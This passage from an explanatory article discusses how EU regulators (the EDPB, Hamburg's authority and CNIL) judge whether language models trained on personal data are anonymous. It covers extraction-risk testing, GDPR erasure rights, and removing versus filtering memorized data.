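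The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person whose data was used to develop it:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
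- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether or not they intended to.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time required and the technology available. They should examine how the developer selected the data and trained the model, who has access to it, and how it performed in tests for regurgitation and other attacks. A model released to the public normally needs tougher testing than one that only a company's own staff can use.

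The first condition resembles the copyright question about storage, and the second resembles the question about output. A filter on a company's server might help with both while the weights stay private. Once the developer publishes the weights, the filter no longer protects them, and direct extraction tests become much more relevant.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights represent statistical relationships between tokens. It said people should instead exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. A company can act on an output far more easily than on the weights, but the claim that models store no personal data is hard to reconcile with experiments in which they produced real people's contact details from their training data. The European Data Protection Board's later opinion accepts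 that a model can be anonymous, but requires the developer to show that it is.

Later guidance has mostly added procedural detail. A report by the privacy specialist Isabel Barberá, commissioned by the board and published in April 2025, describes ways to assess and reduce privacy risks in language models, including the exposure of memorized data. France's regulator, CNIL, issued recommendations in July 2025 on how to decide whether a model is anonymous. It expects developers to document their analysis and generally to test whether attackers can extract personal data.

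### A low average and one person's data

A low extraction rate applies only to the prompts tested, and other extraction methods may recover more. Sampling recovered far more of the Enron emails than greedy decoding did, and combining checkpoints recovered more contact details than the best single setup. In such cases, a developer who reports only the lower figure has not shown that extraction is unlikely with all the means others might reasonably use.

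The average can also be low when some people face a high risk. If a model trained on the contact details of one million people has an average disclosure probability of 0.01% per query, every person might face that same risk, or the model might reveal the details of 100 people every time and never reveal anyone else's. In the second case, the likelihood of disclosure is not insignificant for those 100 people. Since the board's conditions apply to any person, a low average alone can't meet them.

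A random sample of 1,000 of the million people would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 100. Testers should start with the data most likely to be memorized, such as an address in an email signature that appears in thousands of messages, and report the highest probabilities as well as the average. A risk that is spread evenly still adds up on a popular service. If each relevant query had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disclosure, a million such queries would produce about 100 disclosures.

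Xu and colleagues measured the offset effect only on Gutenberg books, and researchers have not established that it carries over to personal data. The effect might be weaker for a phone number, which is a few tokens long and often follows a name that could act as a cue anywhere in the training sequence. On the other hand, a number at the end of a long email thread might be hard to extract without the earlier messages. Until someone plants personal details at different offsets and tests recall, moving sensitive text deeper into training sequences is not an established privacy safeguard. The evidence on repetition is somewhat more relevant to personal data, because the Hubble experiments included biographies.

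Verbatim tests also cover only part of what privacy law protects. Information about a person's illness is personal data however the model words it. A false statement that the model made up about a real person can be personal data too, and unlearning a document won't necessarily prevent it.

### Removing, blocking and making output less likely

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a developer erase their personal data when, for example, the developer no longer needs it, they have withdrawn consent or the developer processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't mention model weights, so whether it applies to a model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data.

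| Measure | What happens to the weights | Duty it might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the data | They carry no more trace of it than those of a model trained without it | Erasure from the model; a ban on storing a copy |
| Blocking output | Nothing, if a filter does the blocking | A ban on certain outputs; a duty to take effective precautions |
| Making output less likely | They may change, but information can remain | A duty to reduce risk; anonymity, if the remaining risk is insignificant for everyone |

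The first half of the Munich judgment concerns copies in the model, and removing them is the only change to the model that clearly complies with such an order. However, Hogan Lovells describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, so a company could also end that storage by withdrawing its models from German servers, without changing their weights.

Removal can also be too narrow for an erasure request. A model retrained without one news article may learn the same facts about a person from ten others, and the person asking for erasure may want all eleven removed. The forget set has to include everything the legal duty covers.

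Blocking fits duties about output better. It could satisfy the second half of the Munich order if the filter also catches altered versions of the lyrics. It might also meet Szpunar's test for a provider if it works in practice. Lowering the probability of a prohibited output is riskier where a single one breaks the rule. In the Suno case, the court found infringement even though one of the matches had taken up to 176 attempts to produce.

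Blocking can arguably sometimes satisfy privacy law too. In Google Spain (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the web page lawfully stays online. A filter on questions about a named person has a similar effect. The comparison is imperfect because the web page belonged to someone else, whereas an AI developer controls the model's weights.

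CNIL treats retraining as the way to act on the model itself, but accepts that retraining can be disproportionate and that effective output filters may then be an alternative. Under Opinion 28/2024, when a developer has processed data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the data concerned or, if necessary and proportionate, the whole model.
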